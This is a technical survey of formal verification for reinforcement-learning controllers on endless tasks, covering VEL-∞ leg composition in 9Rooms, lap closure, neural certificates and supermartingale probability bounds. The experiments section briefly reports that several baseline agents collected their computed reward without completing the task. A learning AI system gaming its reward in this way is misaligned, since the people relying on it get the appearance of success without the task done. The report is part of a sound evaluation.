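In 9Rooms the agent goes from the starting square S to P, then to A, then around the lap A → B → C → D → A. Each leg has its own controller. A small program, which Wang and Zhu call the path policy, keeps track of the current leg, runs its controller and then moves to the next leg. After D → A it returns to A → B.

A leg passes verification if every run from its entry set avoids the walls before the last step, H, and is inside the target region at step H. This target region is the entry set of the next leg. By the theorem, if every leg on the path passes, every run of the path policy satisfies the graph of legs. A run that satisfies the graph also satisfies the specification, so every run carries out the endless task.

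The proof shows by induction that at each hand-over, when one controller replaces another, the agent is inside the entry set of the leg about to start.

1. The agent starts in S, the entry set of the first leg.
2. If the agent is inside a leg's entry set when the leg starts, the proof of that leg applies. The agent touches no wall on the way and ends inside the next leg's entry set.
3. The leg D → A ends in A, where A → B begins, so step 2 applies to the next lap as well.

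The agent therefore visits A once per lap, forever. A leg's check doesn't test step H for walls, but step H is also step 0 of the next leg, whose check includes it.

The printed proof has a small indexing error that doesn't affect the argument. It numbers the legs from the start of the run and assigns controller j mod l to each leg j in the lap, where l is the number of legs in the lap. In 9Rooms, C → D is leg 4 and l is 4, so the formula gives controller 0, which drives from S to P. Because two legs come before the lap, the correct number is 2 + ((j − 2) mod 4).

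Each leg's proof covers a limited number of steps from a given set and does not use another leg's proof. The leg P → A ensures that the agent is in A's entry set the first time. The argument is therefore not circular, even though the proof of A → B relies on D → A ending in the right place, and the proof of D → A relies, through B and C, on A → B.

The inductive invariant consists of all the sets that the verifier computed for the lap, each labelled with its leg and step. With four legs of 20 steps, there are 80 sets. Each leads into the next and the last leads back into the first, so the 80 sets cover any number of laps. The entry set of A is not an inductive invariant by itself, because the agent leaves it on every lap.

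A simpler closure test compares the reachable sets at consecutive steps. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) certify a controller for unlimited time once the reachable set at one step lies inside the set from the step before, if no set so far has touched an unsafe area. The agent can then never leave that earlier set. The test suits a task such as hovering, but an agent that circles through four rooms would fail it because its reachable set keeps moving from room to room. For such an agent, the verifier has to compare sets that are a whole lap apart. For tasks with a goal, Kresse and colleagues also assume that a run is safe once it has entered the goal region, but a circling agent has to leave every goal it reaches.

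Another established way to extend a proof to unlimited time is to find a function of the state that no step can change in the wrong direction. A Lyapunov function, for example, keeps decreasing as the system approaches its resting point. Wang and Zhu conclude that such functions work for simple reach-avoid problems but are hard to apply to tasks that repeat a sequence of goals.

### When a lap closes

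Suppose all four legs of the lap use the controller from the single-leg worked example, rotated to match each leg's direction. An agent that enters a leg within 0.1 of the room's centre along each axis then ends it within about 0.04 of the next room's centre. That is well inside the next entry set, which also has a half-width of 0.1. The same holds for all four legs, so the agent finishes the lap inside the entry set where it started.

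Now suppose the engineer chooses entry sets with a half-width of 0.01. The agent starts closer to the centre, but noise spreads its positions over 20 steps, and it again ends the leg within about 0.04 of the centre. This is larger than 0.01, so the lap doesn't close, even though the controller is the same. The agent is still safe, because the first proof covers every run that starts within 0.1 of the centre, including all of these.

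A short calculation gives the smallest entry set that closes. Let q be the fraction of a deviation that remains after one step and w the largest noise. After H steps, an entry half-width r has become

q^H · r + w · (1 − q^H) / (1 − q).

For q below 1, this is at most r exactly when r is at least w / (1 − q). In the example, q is 0.5 and w is 0.02, so the minimum r is 0.04. This minimum doesn't depend on the length of the leg, so a longer leg wouldn't help an entry set that is too small.

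The remedy is to widen the entry set to the returned set plus a margin. In this example, an entry half-width of 0.044 returns as just over 0.04, so the returned set fits inside the entry set and the proof closes at once. Without the margin, reusing each returned set as the next entry set never quite succeeds. A half-width of 0.01 returns as 0.03999997, and each later return is slightly larger than the last, approaching 0.04 from below.

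The widened set also has a maximum size. It has to stay inside the specification's target region, or arriving in it wouldn't count as visiting the room, and the verifier has to prove the leg from every point in it. With a target half-width of 0.1, the engineer can choose any half-width from 0.04 to 0.1. If the specification set the target half-width at 0.01, widening would change the task, and the original target would be too small for any controller to guarantee arrival.

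The minimum depends on the verifier as well as the controller. The following figures ignore the clipping of actions:

| Controller | How the verifier computes the sets | Smallest half-width that closes |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | Exactly | 0.040 |
| With feedback | Noise in the remainder, fresh Taylor model every 2 steps | 0.067 |
| With feedback | Noise in the remainder, fresh Taylor model every 4 steps | 0.173 |
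| With feedback | Plain intervals | None |
| Without feedback | Exactly | None |

In the third row a closing set exists, but it is too wide for a target of half-width 0.1. The last row shows a real fault. Without feedback, the noise adds 0.02 at every step, so no set can contain all the states reached from it a lap later. A stronger controller lowers the minimum half-width. Raising the gain from 5 to 8 reduces the fraction of a deviation that remains after each step from a half to a fifth, and the minimum falls to 0.025.

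Closure has to hold for every state variable. In the mountain car task, the car shuttles between two positions, and its state includes its speed. If the car returns to its first position faster than the entry set allows, the lap hasn't closed. Wang and Zhu therefore set conditions on both position and speed at each end of the trip.

### Searching the graph of legs

VEL-∞ trains controllers as it searches the graph, rather than training one for every edge in advance. The search uses a version of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method that always continues from the nearest unprocessed vertex. When VEL-∞ processes a vertex, it trains and verifies a controller for each outgoing edge. The length of an edge is H, the number of steps in its proof.

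Jothimurugan and colleagues introduced this kind of on-demand training for graphs without cycles in their 2021 method, DiRL. DiRL gives each edge a weight of −log p, where p is the estimated probability that the edge's controller succeeds, so adding weights along a path is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. It trains the legs in the order the search reaches them because a controller's performance depends on where its training runs began. Training for the second leg starts from positions where the first leg tends to end.

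VEL-∞ replaces these sampled arrivals with a proved set. After verifying a leg, it tightens the target region to the box around the leg's final computed set. The next leg must be verified only for starts inside this box, and its practice runs begin at random positions there. In the worked example, tightening reduces the entry set's half-width from 0.1 to 0.04 and its area by 84%.

A smaller entry set makes the next leg easier to prove, but it can make the lap harder to close. The search tightens A when it verifies P → A, before it has trained any leg of the lap, and the leg D → A must later end inside the tightened box. Suppose the controller for P → A has a gain of 8 and arrives within 0.025 of the centre, while the lap's controllers have a gain of 5 and return within 0.04. The lap then fails to close, although it would have closed with the original region. VEL-∞ trains the controller for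 D → A with the tightened box as its target, so the constrained distillation may find a stronger controller that ends inside it. If it doesn't, the engineer can restore part of the original region and prove A → B again from the wider set.

Tightening also requires care where two legs lead into the same region. Suppose a task lets the agent go to either of two rooms and then on to a third. If the printed algorithm verifies both incoming legs before it processes the third region, it narrows that region once for each leg. The second narrowing can cut off positions where agents from the first room arrive, and the proofs of later legs would no longer cover those positions. 9Rooms avoids this problem because only A has two incoming legs, and the search does not narrow A again when it verifies D → A.

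A safer design keeps a separate entry set for each route. Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros (2022), in *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives*, search an automaton for a sequence of existing network controllers and verify each transition during the search. Before searching, they copy every state reachable by several paths, so that only one path leads to each copy. This copying ends because their tasks are finite. On an endless task it would never stop, since each lap adds another path to the same room. The closure check makes the copying unnecessary.

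When the graph contains several possible laps, VEL-∞ chooses the one with the fewest steps. It compares the length of the approach only if two laps are equally long. For example, it chooses a lap of 80 steps with an approach of 100 steps over a lap of 81 steps with no approach. Agents following these two routes have taken the same number of steps after 100 laps, and from then on the agent on the shorter lap is ahead.

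This rule matters in the 16Rooms task, which offers two circuits. The first connects four rooms that are two rooms apart. The second connects four adjacent rooms but requires a visit to another room first, which adds a leg to the approach. Its rooms are half as far apart, so each lap should be shorter unless the walls force a detour.

The search may still miss the best route. As printed, it returns as soon as it has verified any leg into the target region, while Dijkstra's algorithm would first rule out shorter paths. The agent may then take more steps than necessary, but the proof remains valid.

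### Handing over from one controller to the next

Wang and Zhu define the hand-over in two ways. The verifier checks that the agent is inside the next region at the fixed step H, but the path policy switches controllers as soon as the agent enters that region, which may be earlier. The theorem still holds because an agent that switches early starts the next leg inside that leg's entry set, and every run is in the region at step H and so switches by then.

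This reasoning requires the program to test for the same region from which the verifier proved the next leg. In the worked example, the target region runs from 0.9 to 1.1, and the agent enters it at step 18 or 19, near its closer edge. If the program switches there, the next leg can start 0.1 from the centre. A proof from the full region covers this start. But if the verifier proved the next leg only from the tightened box, 0.96 to 1.04, the controller would run outside its proof from the first hand-over on, even though every leg had been proved. The program can match the tightened proof by switching either at step 20 or on entering the tightened box, which every run does by step 20.

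Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros use the fixed-step rule throughout. Each controller runs for exactly the number of steps after which the computed set lies inside the target. The rule is simple to implement, but the agent may spend steps inside a room it has already reached.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) models a task with varying arrival times as one with fixed hand-over times. It divides a racetrack into segments and gives a small car 30 steps to complete each one. A car that takes too long enters an error state, and one that finishes early waits until the next segment starts, whereas a real car would drive on. This difference is harmless on an empty track, because waiting doesn't change the positions and headings that the car passes through. But if other cars were moving on the track, the model would put them in the wrong places.

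In that racing example, the car also finishes each segment with the same heading that every segment starts with, so the segments can follow each other in any order as long as the car's perception makes no errors. Similarly, if all legs shared one entry set, measured from the centre of each room, an engineer could rearrange the rooms of a lap without checking the hand-overs again.

At each hand-over, the program can also check whether the agent's actual state is in the entry set, which takes only a few comparisons. If it isn't, something such as noise beyond the stated limit has violated the model, and the program can stop the agent before it runs a controller whose proof doesn't cover that state.

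### The experiments

Wang and Zhu tested VEL-∞ on eight tasks in six simulated environments.

| Environment | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 9Rooms | Visit one room, then circle through four others |
| 16Rooms | Circle through one of two sets of four rooms |
| MountainCar | Drive back and forth between two peaks |
| FlatWorld | Reach a yellow region and stay there; alternate between yellow and red without touching blue |
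| TORA, a cart on a spring | Reach the resting point and stay there |
| QuadRotor, a drone in two dimensions | Hover at a point; fly in a triangle between three points |

VEL-∞ produced a controller with a complete proof for every task. When a task requires the agent to stay in a region, the lap is a single leg from that region back to itself, and the agent may not leave the region during it. The mountain car, TORA and the drone have nonlinear dynamics, and the drone has six state variables: two for position, one for tilt, and the rate of change of each. The result therefore extends beyond the simple motion of 9Rooms.

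Wang and Zhu compared their method with five learning methods that give no proof. For DiRL, they wrote out five laps in the specification and reused its controllers for any laps beyond those. LCER learns from visits to the accepting states of an automaton. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* introduced CyclER, which considers the different cycles through the automaton that would satisfy the task and rewards the agent for its progress along the one where it got furthest. TLTL and BHNR calculate a reward from how clearly a run satisfies or violates the formula.

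No one knows how to compute the exact probability that one of these controllers would succeed forever, so Wang and Zhu scored visits to the goal instead. The first visit counts 1, the second 0.95, the third 0.95², and so on. For VEL-∞ and DiRL, a visit means reaching a final vertex of the graph, which happens once per lap in 9Rooms. For the other methods, it means reaching an accepting state of the automaton.

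Endless visits would score 20 and five visits about 4.5, so a low score can show that a method has not learned to circle. But 100 visits already score 19.9, so the score barely distinguishes a controller that fails after 100 laps from one that never fails.

On seven of the eight tasks, VEL-∞ needed the fewest training steps to reach a high score. Its score stayed flat for most of the training and then rose quickly, because the agent cannot complete a lap until the last leg has a controller. LCER did poorly, especially in the two room environments. Wang and Zhu suggest that LCER cannot make enough use of the task's structure, since an agent in these environments has to reach several rooms before it earns any reward. CyclER, TLTL and BHNR made limited progress, often because their agents found ways to collect the calculated reward without completing the task. Counts of goal visits after training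 showed that the comparison methods often failed to produce controllers that keep repeating the task.

The exception was the FlatWorld task of reaching the yellow region and staying there, where VEL-∞ was not the most sample-efficient method. Dividing a task into legs helps little when there is only one destination, but this can't fully explain the result, because VEL-∞ came first on the TORA and hovering tasks, which have the same form.

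The comparison counts only steps in the simulated environment. It leaves out the computing time of the verifier, which VEL-∞ runs many times during distillation and the other methods don't need. VEL-∞ therefore needs fewer simulated steps, but it may not finish training sooner. Its verifier also requires a formula for the dynamics.

### What the method requires

Wang and Zhu name three limitations. The first is that the verifier needs an explicit model of the environment. They assume the dynamics follow a known formula made up of polynomials and trigonometric functions, and acknowledge that the approach may not scale to complex dynamics. They propose using learned models in future work.

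VEL-∞ also proves only that every run succeeds, which requires the noise to be bounded. If the noise were normally distributed, a push of any size would be possible at every step, so no leg could pass verification, however good its controller. Wang and Zhu suggest analysing the legs and their composition probabilistically instead.

The last limitation is that the specification language covers only part of LTL. Other parts of LTL, such as GR(1), also allow efficient methods. Some tasks can be expressed in GR(1) but not in the language of VEL-∞, and vice versa. Methods for GR(1) work on finite sets of states and actions, so using one in a room with continuous positions would first require dividing the floor into cells.

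## Checking the neural network without distillation

The proofs for 9Rooms cover a distilled linear controller, so an engineer who wants to deploy the original network has to verify the network itself. Checking its decisions one at a time doesn't take much compute but proves little about whole runs. Proofs that hold for unlimited time also exist, but so far they cover small networks and mostly tasks without walls.

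### One decision at a time

Many robots navigate by lidar, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along several laser beams. The controller has no map and receives only these distances and the relative position of the goal. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) gives the step-wise check for an obstacle straight ahead, using five beams and distances scaled to between 0 and 1. The check covers inputs where the middle beam reads at most 0.05, its two neighbours read 0.03 to 0.08, and the outer two read at least 0.95, wherever the goal is. For all such inputs, the network's score for "forward" must be lower than its scores for "left" and "right".

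*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) reports checks of this kind on 780 networks that steer a small wheeled robot with seven sensor beams. Each network had two hidden layers of 16 neurons and had succeeded in at least 96% of its training runs. The three checks covered an obstacle straight ahead, slightly to the left and slightly to the right. Most checks took seconds, and 752 networks failed at least one. A faster search, which follows the network's gradient towards bad inputs, found 1,421 collisions, compared with 2,126 for the verifier.

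A network that passes verification can still cause a crash, partly because the checks cover only the situations that someone wrote down as rules. Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli note that earlier work used three to five such rules. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses a short list of rules for lidar navigation and states that these rules do not guarantee absolute safety.

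Another reason is that a decision can make a later crash unavoidable. Suppose a cart rolls towards a wall at 2 metres per step and can change its speed by at most 0.5 at each step. If it brakes as hard as possible, it travels another 1.5 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 3 metres. If the wall is 2.8 metres away, the cart can no longer stop in time, but every decision passes the check because the cart cannot hit the wall in the next step even by accelerating.

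A controller can pass verification at more states than another and still crash more often. He and colleagues tested lidar controllers at every state along recorded runs, checking whether a small sensor error could cause a collision within one control step. One controller passed at 98.4% of states but crashed in 15% of runs, while another passed at 97.4% of states and crashed in 4% of runs. A run had about 90 states, so even the higher pass rate leaves more than one failing state per run on average.

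### When one-step rules are enough

A better rule is that the cart must still have room to stop after the next step. A cart that has room to stop now can always obey this rule by braking. If a verifier proves that the network obeys the rule in every state with room to stop, the cart will never hit the wall, however long it runs.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) turns this idea into a general method called VerSAILLE. The engineer first proves in a formal logic that any controller obeying a certain rule is safe forever. A network verifier then checks that the network obeys the rule. On a benchmark in which aircraft avoid each other by climbing or descending, the method proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and mapped out the counterexamples in others.

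The agent in 9Rooms has no momentum, so a simpler rule would be enough: every step that starts outside the walls must also end outside them, whatever the noise. But a trained network may well break this rule at positions the agent never visits. The engineer then needs an inductive invariant, a smaller set of positions that contains all the starting positions and that the agent cannot leave.

### Robots that never arrive

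Obeying the obstacle rules also doesn't guarantee that the robot will reach its goal. Amir and colleagues looked for one kind of failure, in which the robot alternates between left and right turns on the spot forever. Each turn is 30 degrees, the angle between neighbouring beams, so it shifts the readings along by one beam and adds only one new reading. The verifier can therefore follow several decisions without a map. One turn each way returns the robot to where it started, so the run is a lasso, meaning that it ends in a cycle that repeats forever.

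Of the 780 networks, 619 could get stuck this way. Amir and colleagues also looked for full circles of twelve turns in the same direction. Those checks often took hours, and some reached the 12-hour limit. Only two networks passed all the collision and loop checks. Even with these two, the robot might circle an obstacle forever, because the checks cover only loops in which it stays in place.

### Polyhedra that the closed loop cannot leave

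*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) gave the first method for proving that a network keeps a moving system safe for unlimited time. The method computes reachable sets step by step, as in the proof of a leg. Its closure test resembles that of Kresse and colleagues, except that a new set only has to lie inside the union of all earlier sets, rather than inside the last set.

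Exact sets would quickly become too complicated, so the program encloses them in polyhedra. The user chooses the directions of the faces in advance. For each direction, the program finds how far the next states can extend and places a face there. In two dimensions, four directions can give a box, and eight can give an octagon.

Finding the furthest point is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU neuron needs one such variable, b, which is 0 or 1. Write u for the neuron's input, z for its output and M for a number larger than any value in the network:

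0 ≤ z − u ≤ M · b and 0 ≤ z ≤ M · (1 − b)

If b is 0, the output equals the input. If b is 1, the output is zero and the input can't be positive. These constraints describe the neuron exactly. The same program contains the rule of motion, so the solver pairs each state with the action the network takes there. This avoids the main error of plain intervals. Some over-approximation remains, because the polyhedra are larger than the true sets and the program replaces nonlinear motion with a table of intervals.

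The choice of directions can decide whether the proof succeeds. In the cruise control benchmark, one car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. With boxes, the computed distance between the cars falls to zero, which counts as a crash. Octagons track the distance, but both cars keep moving down the road, so no new set ever lies inside the old ones. Bacci and colleagues therefore chose directions that track the distance but not the cars' absolute positions, and the proof succeeded.

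The other two benchmarks are cart-pole and a bouncing ball that the controller has to hit to keep bouncing. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, or 32 for the ball, and chose from a finite list of actions. Each proof had to finish within 300 seconds.

| Benchmark | Face directions | Controllers proved safe | Average time of successful proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | Box | 11 of 11 | 40 s |
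| Bouncing ball | Octagon | 11 of 11 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | Chosen by hand | 20 of 22 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, small sensor error | Chosen by hand | 5 of 22 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.001 s | Chosen by hand | 4 of 6 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.02 s | Chosen by hand | 3 of 6 | 174 s |

Bacci and colleagues conclude that sensor error makes most of the cruise controllers unsafe. But their method can't prove that a controller is unsafe, so over-approximation or the time limit may explain some of the failures to prove safety. For cart-pole, they removed the limit on the cart's position, so the proof covers the pole staying up but not the cart staying on its track.

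They also tried plain range analysis, which computes from the network alone the range of observations for which the network might choose each action. This failed for every controller, either because the computed sets included unsafe states or because the analysis ran out of time. Suppose that at 15 metres a cruise controller brakes if the car is fast and accelerates if it is slow. The ranges for the two actions can then overlap, and in the overlap the analysis has to allow a fast car to accelerate.

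### Networks with memory

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extended verification to recurrent networks, to several agents acting at once and to all of linear temporal logic. The closed loop must be piecewise linear, meaning that linear formulas describe it on each of finitely many regions. ReLU networks have this form, and the program approximates other dynamics with piecewise linear functions.

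No algorithm can verify every recurrent network over an unlimited number of steps. A recurrent network can simulate any computer program, because the digits of the numbers in its hidden state can store the program's memory. The proof in the appendix of *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* puts such a network in an environment that passes each action back as the next observation. Deciding whether the first output ever exceeds a given number is then as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, which no algorithm can do in every case. The proof requires numbers with unlimited digits. On a real computer the hidden state has finitely many values, but a state of 32 numbers with 32 bits each has 2^1024 possible values, too many to check one by one.

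For a fixed number of steps, the problem is solvable. Hosseini and colleagues use three procedures to get from a limited number of steps to an unlimited horizon:

- **Unrolling** follows all runs for k steps. If every run reaches A within k steps, F A holds. If some run hits a wall, G ¬wall fails. Unrolling can't prove G ¬wall.
- **Lasso search** looks for a lasso-shaped run that avoids A, which shows that F A fails. The repeated state has to include the network's memory.
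- **Inductive invariants** prove G ¬wall. The program can start from the initial states and add reachable ones until nothing new appears, as Bacci and colleagues do. Or it can start from all conceivable states and apply the rule of motion until the remaining ones are all safe.

The printed lasso algorithm has a flaw. It reports a lasso if the sets of states reachable at two different steps overlap, but the overlap may come from two different runs. Suppose an agent starts anywhere between 0 and 1 and moves right by 1 at each step. Position 1 is reachable at steps 0 and 1, so the algorithm would report that some run never gets to 5, although every run does. The program has to require that a single run visit the same state twice.

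### Fast bounds and exact constraints

The procedures rely on two solvers. Bound propagation through time computes, step by step, an interval for every quantity in the network, its memory and the environment. It is fast but over-approximates the possible values. Recursive mixed-integer linear programming adds a copy of the exact constraints for each step. The number of variables grows linearly with the number of steps, but solving time can grow exponentially.

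In an example from the paper, a small recurrent network receives two inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 at each step. It computes

- y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),
- y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),
- z = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + previous z), where z starts at 0.

Bound propagation gives a range of 0 to 1 for y₁ and 0 to 2 for y₂, so it allows z to grow by 1 at each step. It can prove that z is at most 2 after two steps, but not after three. In fact, y₁ is never larger than y₂, so z stays at 0, and the exact solver can prove the bound.

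Hosseini and colleagues combine the fast bounds with the exact solver. The bounds show that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the ReLU in y₂ has no effect and the solver needs one fewer integer variable. Lasso search can use only the exact solver, because an over-approximated set might contain a repeated state that no run reaches.

### What the experiments proved

The only safety proofs for unlimited time were for cart-pole. Each controller had to keep the pole's angle below a limit and the cart within 1 unit of the centre. Hosseini and colleagues tested three recurrent networks with four angle limits each:

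- With one layer of 16 units, the network failed all four tests, each in under three seconds.
- With one layer of 32 units, the program proved the strictest limit in 41 seconds. It timed out after 10,000 seconds on two looser limits and ended without a proof on the other. A proof of the strictest limit implies the rest, so the extra runs were unnecessary.
- With two layers of 16 units, the program reported proofs for all four limits in 5 to 12 seconds.

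Three of the last four proofs do not fit the algorithm as printed. In each, the program started from all conceivable states and stopped at depth 1. At that depth, the printed algorithm accepts only if every conceivable state already meets the requirement. But the paper gives a range of −4.8 to 4.8 for the cart's position, and the requirement allows only −1 to 1. The program must have used a different test or a smaller range.

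The pendulum experiments checked whether a controller always eventually swings the pendulum upright. The networks had 10 or 20 recurrent units, and the search went up to 20 steps. The fast bounds settled none of the twelve cases. The exact solver needed up to 8,626 seconds, and three cases timed out.

For a simulated moon lander, the test covered only whether its tilt stays within a limit after a given number of steps, up to ten. The network had two layers of 32 units. At ten steps, the combined method took 396 to 553 seconds, about a quarter as long as the exact solver alone. An older tool timed out at six steps.

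The only navigation task had two or four agents moving towards landmarks, and each agent's network had two layers of eight units. Each operator in the formulas covered at most nine time steps, and the solving time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. According to the paper, the first agent eventually reaches a landmark and stays there, but does not keep returning to landmarks. Under the printed definitions, any agent with the first property must also have the second, so the labels are probably swapped.

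### What rooms add

None of the unlimited-time results above involves rooms. In cruise control, the safe states are those where the distance is positive, and in cart-pole, those where the pole's angle is within its limits. Each of these sets is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. The free space in 9Rooms is not convex, because the point halfway between the centres of targets A (2.5, 1.5) and C (1.5, 2.5) is (2, 2), where two inner walls cross. No single safe polyhedron can therefore contain the whole lap, but a union of small polyhedra can, as long as each one fits through the doorways.

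As on a grid, the invariant also has to pair each position with the stage of the task, which the network needs as an input. Henzinger and colleagues define their certificates on such pairs, using an automaton state as the stage. With polyhedra, a program could keep separate sets for each stage. When a polyhedron partly overlaps a target, it would split the polyhedron into the part that moves to the next stage and the part that does not. A recurrent network might track the stage internally, but the verifier would still have to track it separately, because the network's memory could be wrong.

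The 9Rooms rule, including the clipping of actions, is piecewise linear, so the exact solver of Hosseini and colleagues could in principle handle a ReLU controller without approximation. To prove that the agent keeps returning to A forever, the solver would have to find an invariant set and show that the agent reaches A from every state in it within some fixed number of steps. But a lap takes at least 32 steps, and Hosseini and colleagues tested the solver only up to about 20. Verifying a single leg, which takes at least eight steps, looks more realistic. The engineer could then join the legs as Wang and Zhu do for linear controllers.

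### Neural certificates

A certificate avoids long computations because its conditions concern single steps. For safety, it can be a function that is at most zero at the start, positive inside every wall, and never goes from zero or below to a positive value in one step. Proving that the agent visits A infinitely often requires a second function, which is never negative and falls by at least a fixed amount at every step outside A. Since it can't fall forever, the agent must return to A. For the lap, an upper bound on the number of steps until the next visit to A would work as this function, with the task stage as one of its inputs.

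*Vector Certificates for ω-regular Specifications* (2026) gives conditions for proving that a system visits a set infinitely often. *Control Closure Certificates* (2025) combines conditions for finitely and infinitely many visits to construct controllers for endless tasks. Neither method requires the certificate to be a neural network, but training one is a way to find a suitable function.

The usual procedure alternates between a learner, which trains the certificate on sampled states, and a verifier, which searches all states for a violation. The learner adds any counterexample to its samples. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes this approach for general temporal specifications and calls the results "neural proofs". The proof comes from the verifier's check, which uses the full model, while the samples only help to find the certificate.

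That check is the bottleneck because it has to cover the certificate and the controller together, over every state in the region. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, note that exact checks are difficult to scale to many state variables or deeper networks, so they train the controller and certificate together using interval bounds that take little computation. Their certificates show contraction, meaning that nearby runs move closer together over time. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) also builds the certificate conditions into training, for reach-avoid tasks with random noise.

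*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) moves part of the check to run time, when a monitor verifies the certificate only around the current state and for a limited number of steps ahead. This needs much less computation than checking the whole region, but it cannot prove before the agent starts that every lap will succeed.

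## Bounding the chance of success under random noise

The proofs described so far cover every run that the noise limits allow, however unlikely. Some good controllers can't be verified this way. Normally distributed noise has no limits, and even when noise is bounded, runs that would practically never occur can make a proof fail, as in the single-leg example without feedback. For such controllers, a verifier can use the noise's whole distribution, not just its limits, to prove that a leg succeeds with probability at least p.

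### Reach-avoid supermartingales

The certificate for such a proof is a reach-avoid supermartingale, which Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*. It is a function V that gives every position a number and meets four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 at every starting position.
- V is at least λ at every unsafe position, where λ is a number above 1.
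- Outside the target, wherever V is at most λ, the expected value of V after the next step is lower than its present value by at least a fixed amount ε > 0.

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present one, like the money of a gambler in a casino. A gambler who starts with 1 dollar in such a game has at most a 1/λ chance of ever owning λ dollars. The proof for the agent uses the same idea:

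1. Follow V along a run. If the agent enters the target, stop and record 0. If V reaches λ first, stop and record λ.
2. The expected value of this record never rises, so it stays at or below 1.
3. Let q be the probability that V ever reaches λ. Those runs alone contribute q · λ to the expected value, so q · λ is at most 1 and q is at most 1/λ.
4. A run can't wander between the two outcomes forever. The expected value starts at 1 or less, can't become negative, and loses at least ε for every step that a run continues. Runs therefore stop after at most 1/ε steps on average.
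5. With probability at least 1 − 1/λ, then, the agent reaches the target before V reaches λ, and so without touching a wall.

The method can't prove certainty when there are walls, because p = 1 would need an infinite λ.

For example, an agent starts at cell 2 of a corridor of numbered cells, with the target at cell 0 and a wall at cell 5. Each step takes it one cell closer to the target with probability 0.9 and one further away with probability 0.1. The function V = 3^(x−2), where x is the agent's cell, is 1 at the start and 27 at the wall. A step triples V with probability 0.1 and divides it by three with probability 0.9, so its expected next value is 0.6 · V. This proves that the agent succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/27, or 96.3%, while the exact probability is 99.86%.

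### The tighter bound

In 2023 Žikelić and colleagues built these certificates into a method for tasks with several legs, called CLAPS, and proved a better bound from the same function. Let γ be the factor by which V shrinks in expectation at each step (0.6 in the corridor), and let N be a number of steps within which the agent certainly can't reach a wall any sooner (3 in the corridor). Dividing V by γ^t after t steps gives another quantity that never rises in expectation. By the time the agent reaches a wall, at least N steps have passed, so this quantity is at least λ/γ^N. The casino argument then gives

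probability of success ≥ 1 − γ^N / λ.

For the corridor, this is 1 − 0.216/27, or 99.2%.

When V is a neural network, CLAPS obtains N from the network's Lipschitz constant L_V, which is the most that V can change per unit of distance. If each step covers a distance of at most Δ, V rises by at most L_V · Δ per step. Rising from 1 to λ then takes at least (λ − 1)/(L_V · Δ) steps, and N is this number rounded down. The paper illustrates the gain with γ = 0.99, L_V = 5 and Δ = 0.1. The last column below gives the values for N = 3.

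| λ | Simple bound | Tighter bound as printed | Tighter bound with N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.91820 | 0.9030 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99866 | 0.9903 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.99999 | 0.99903 |

The printed values are too optimistic for 9Rooms. A minor error is that the exponent is 2λ, while the theorem gives 2(λ − 1), so the first value should be 0.9165. A larger error is that the table keeps L_V at 5 while λ grows. If the walls are where *VeRecycle* puts them, the nearest one is 0.35 units from the starting square, and V must rise from 1 to λ over that distance. For λ = 100, this requires a slope of at least 283. A steeper V means a smaller N, and since the agent could cover 0.35 units in four steps, the formula can never give more than N = 3.

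The paper concludes that a λ of about 100 is enough to prove a 99.9% chance of success for a leg, compared with 1,000 under the simple bound. With N = 3 and the same γ, λ must still be about 970. The theorem itself is correct, and it helps more when V falls quickly, as it does in the corridor.

### Training a certificate and checking it on a mesh

CLAPS uses the usual learner-verifier loop, but trains the controller along with V, both as neural networks. It first trains the controller with ordinary reinforcement learning. The learner then trains both networks, penalising sampled positions where V is above 1 at the start, is below λ in a wall, or fails to decrease outside the target. V's output layer can't produce negative numbers, so the nonnegativity condition always holds.

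The verifier then has to establish the conditions for all positions. For the starting region and the walls, it divides the floor into cells and uses interval arithmetic to bound V over each cell. The expected fall is harder, and the verifier checks it only at the points of a grid, with a margin that covers the positions in between. At each grid point, it requires

expected V after the next step < V now − τ · K, with K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1).

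The mesh τ is the greatest distance from any position to its nearest grid point, and L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the controller. Over a distance τ, V can change by at most L_V · τ. The controller's action can change by at most L_π · τ, so the next position can change by at most L_f · (L_π + 1) · τ, and V at that next position by at most L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1) · τ. The margin, τ · K, is the sum of the two bounds on the change in V.

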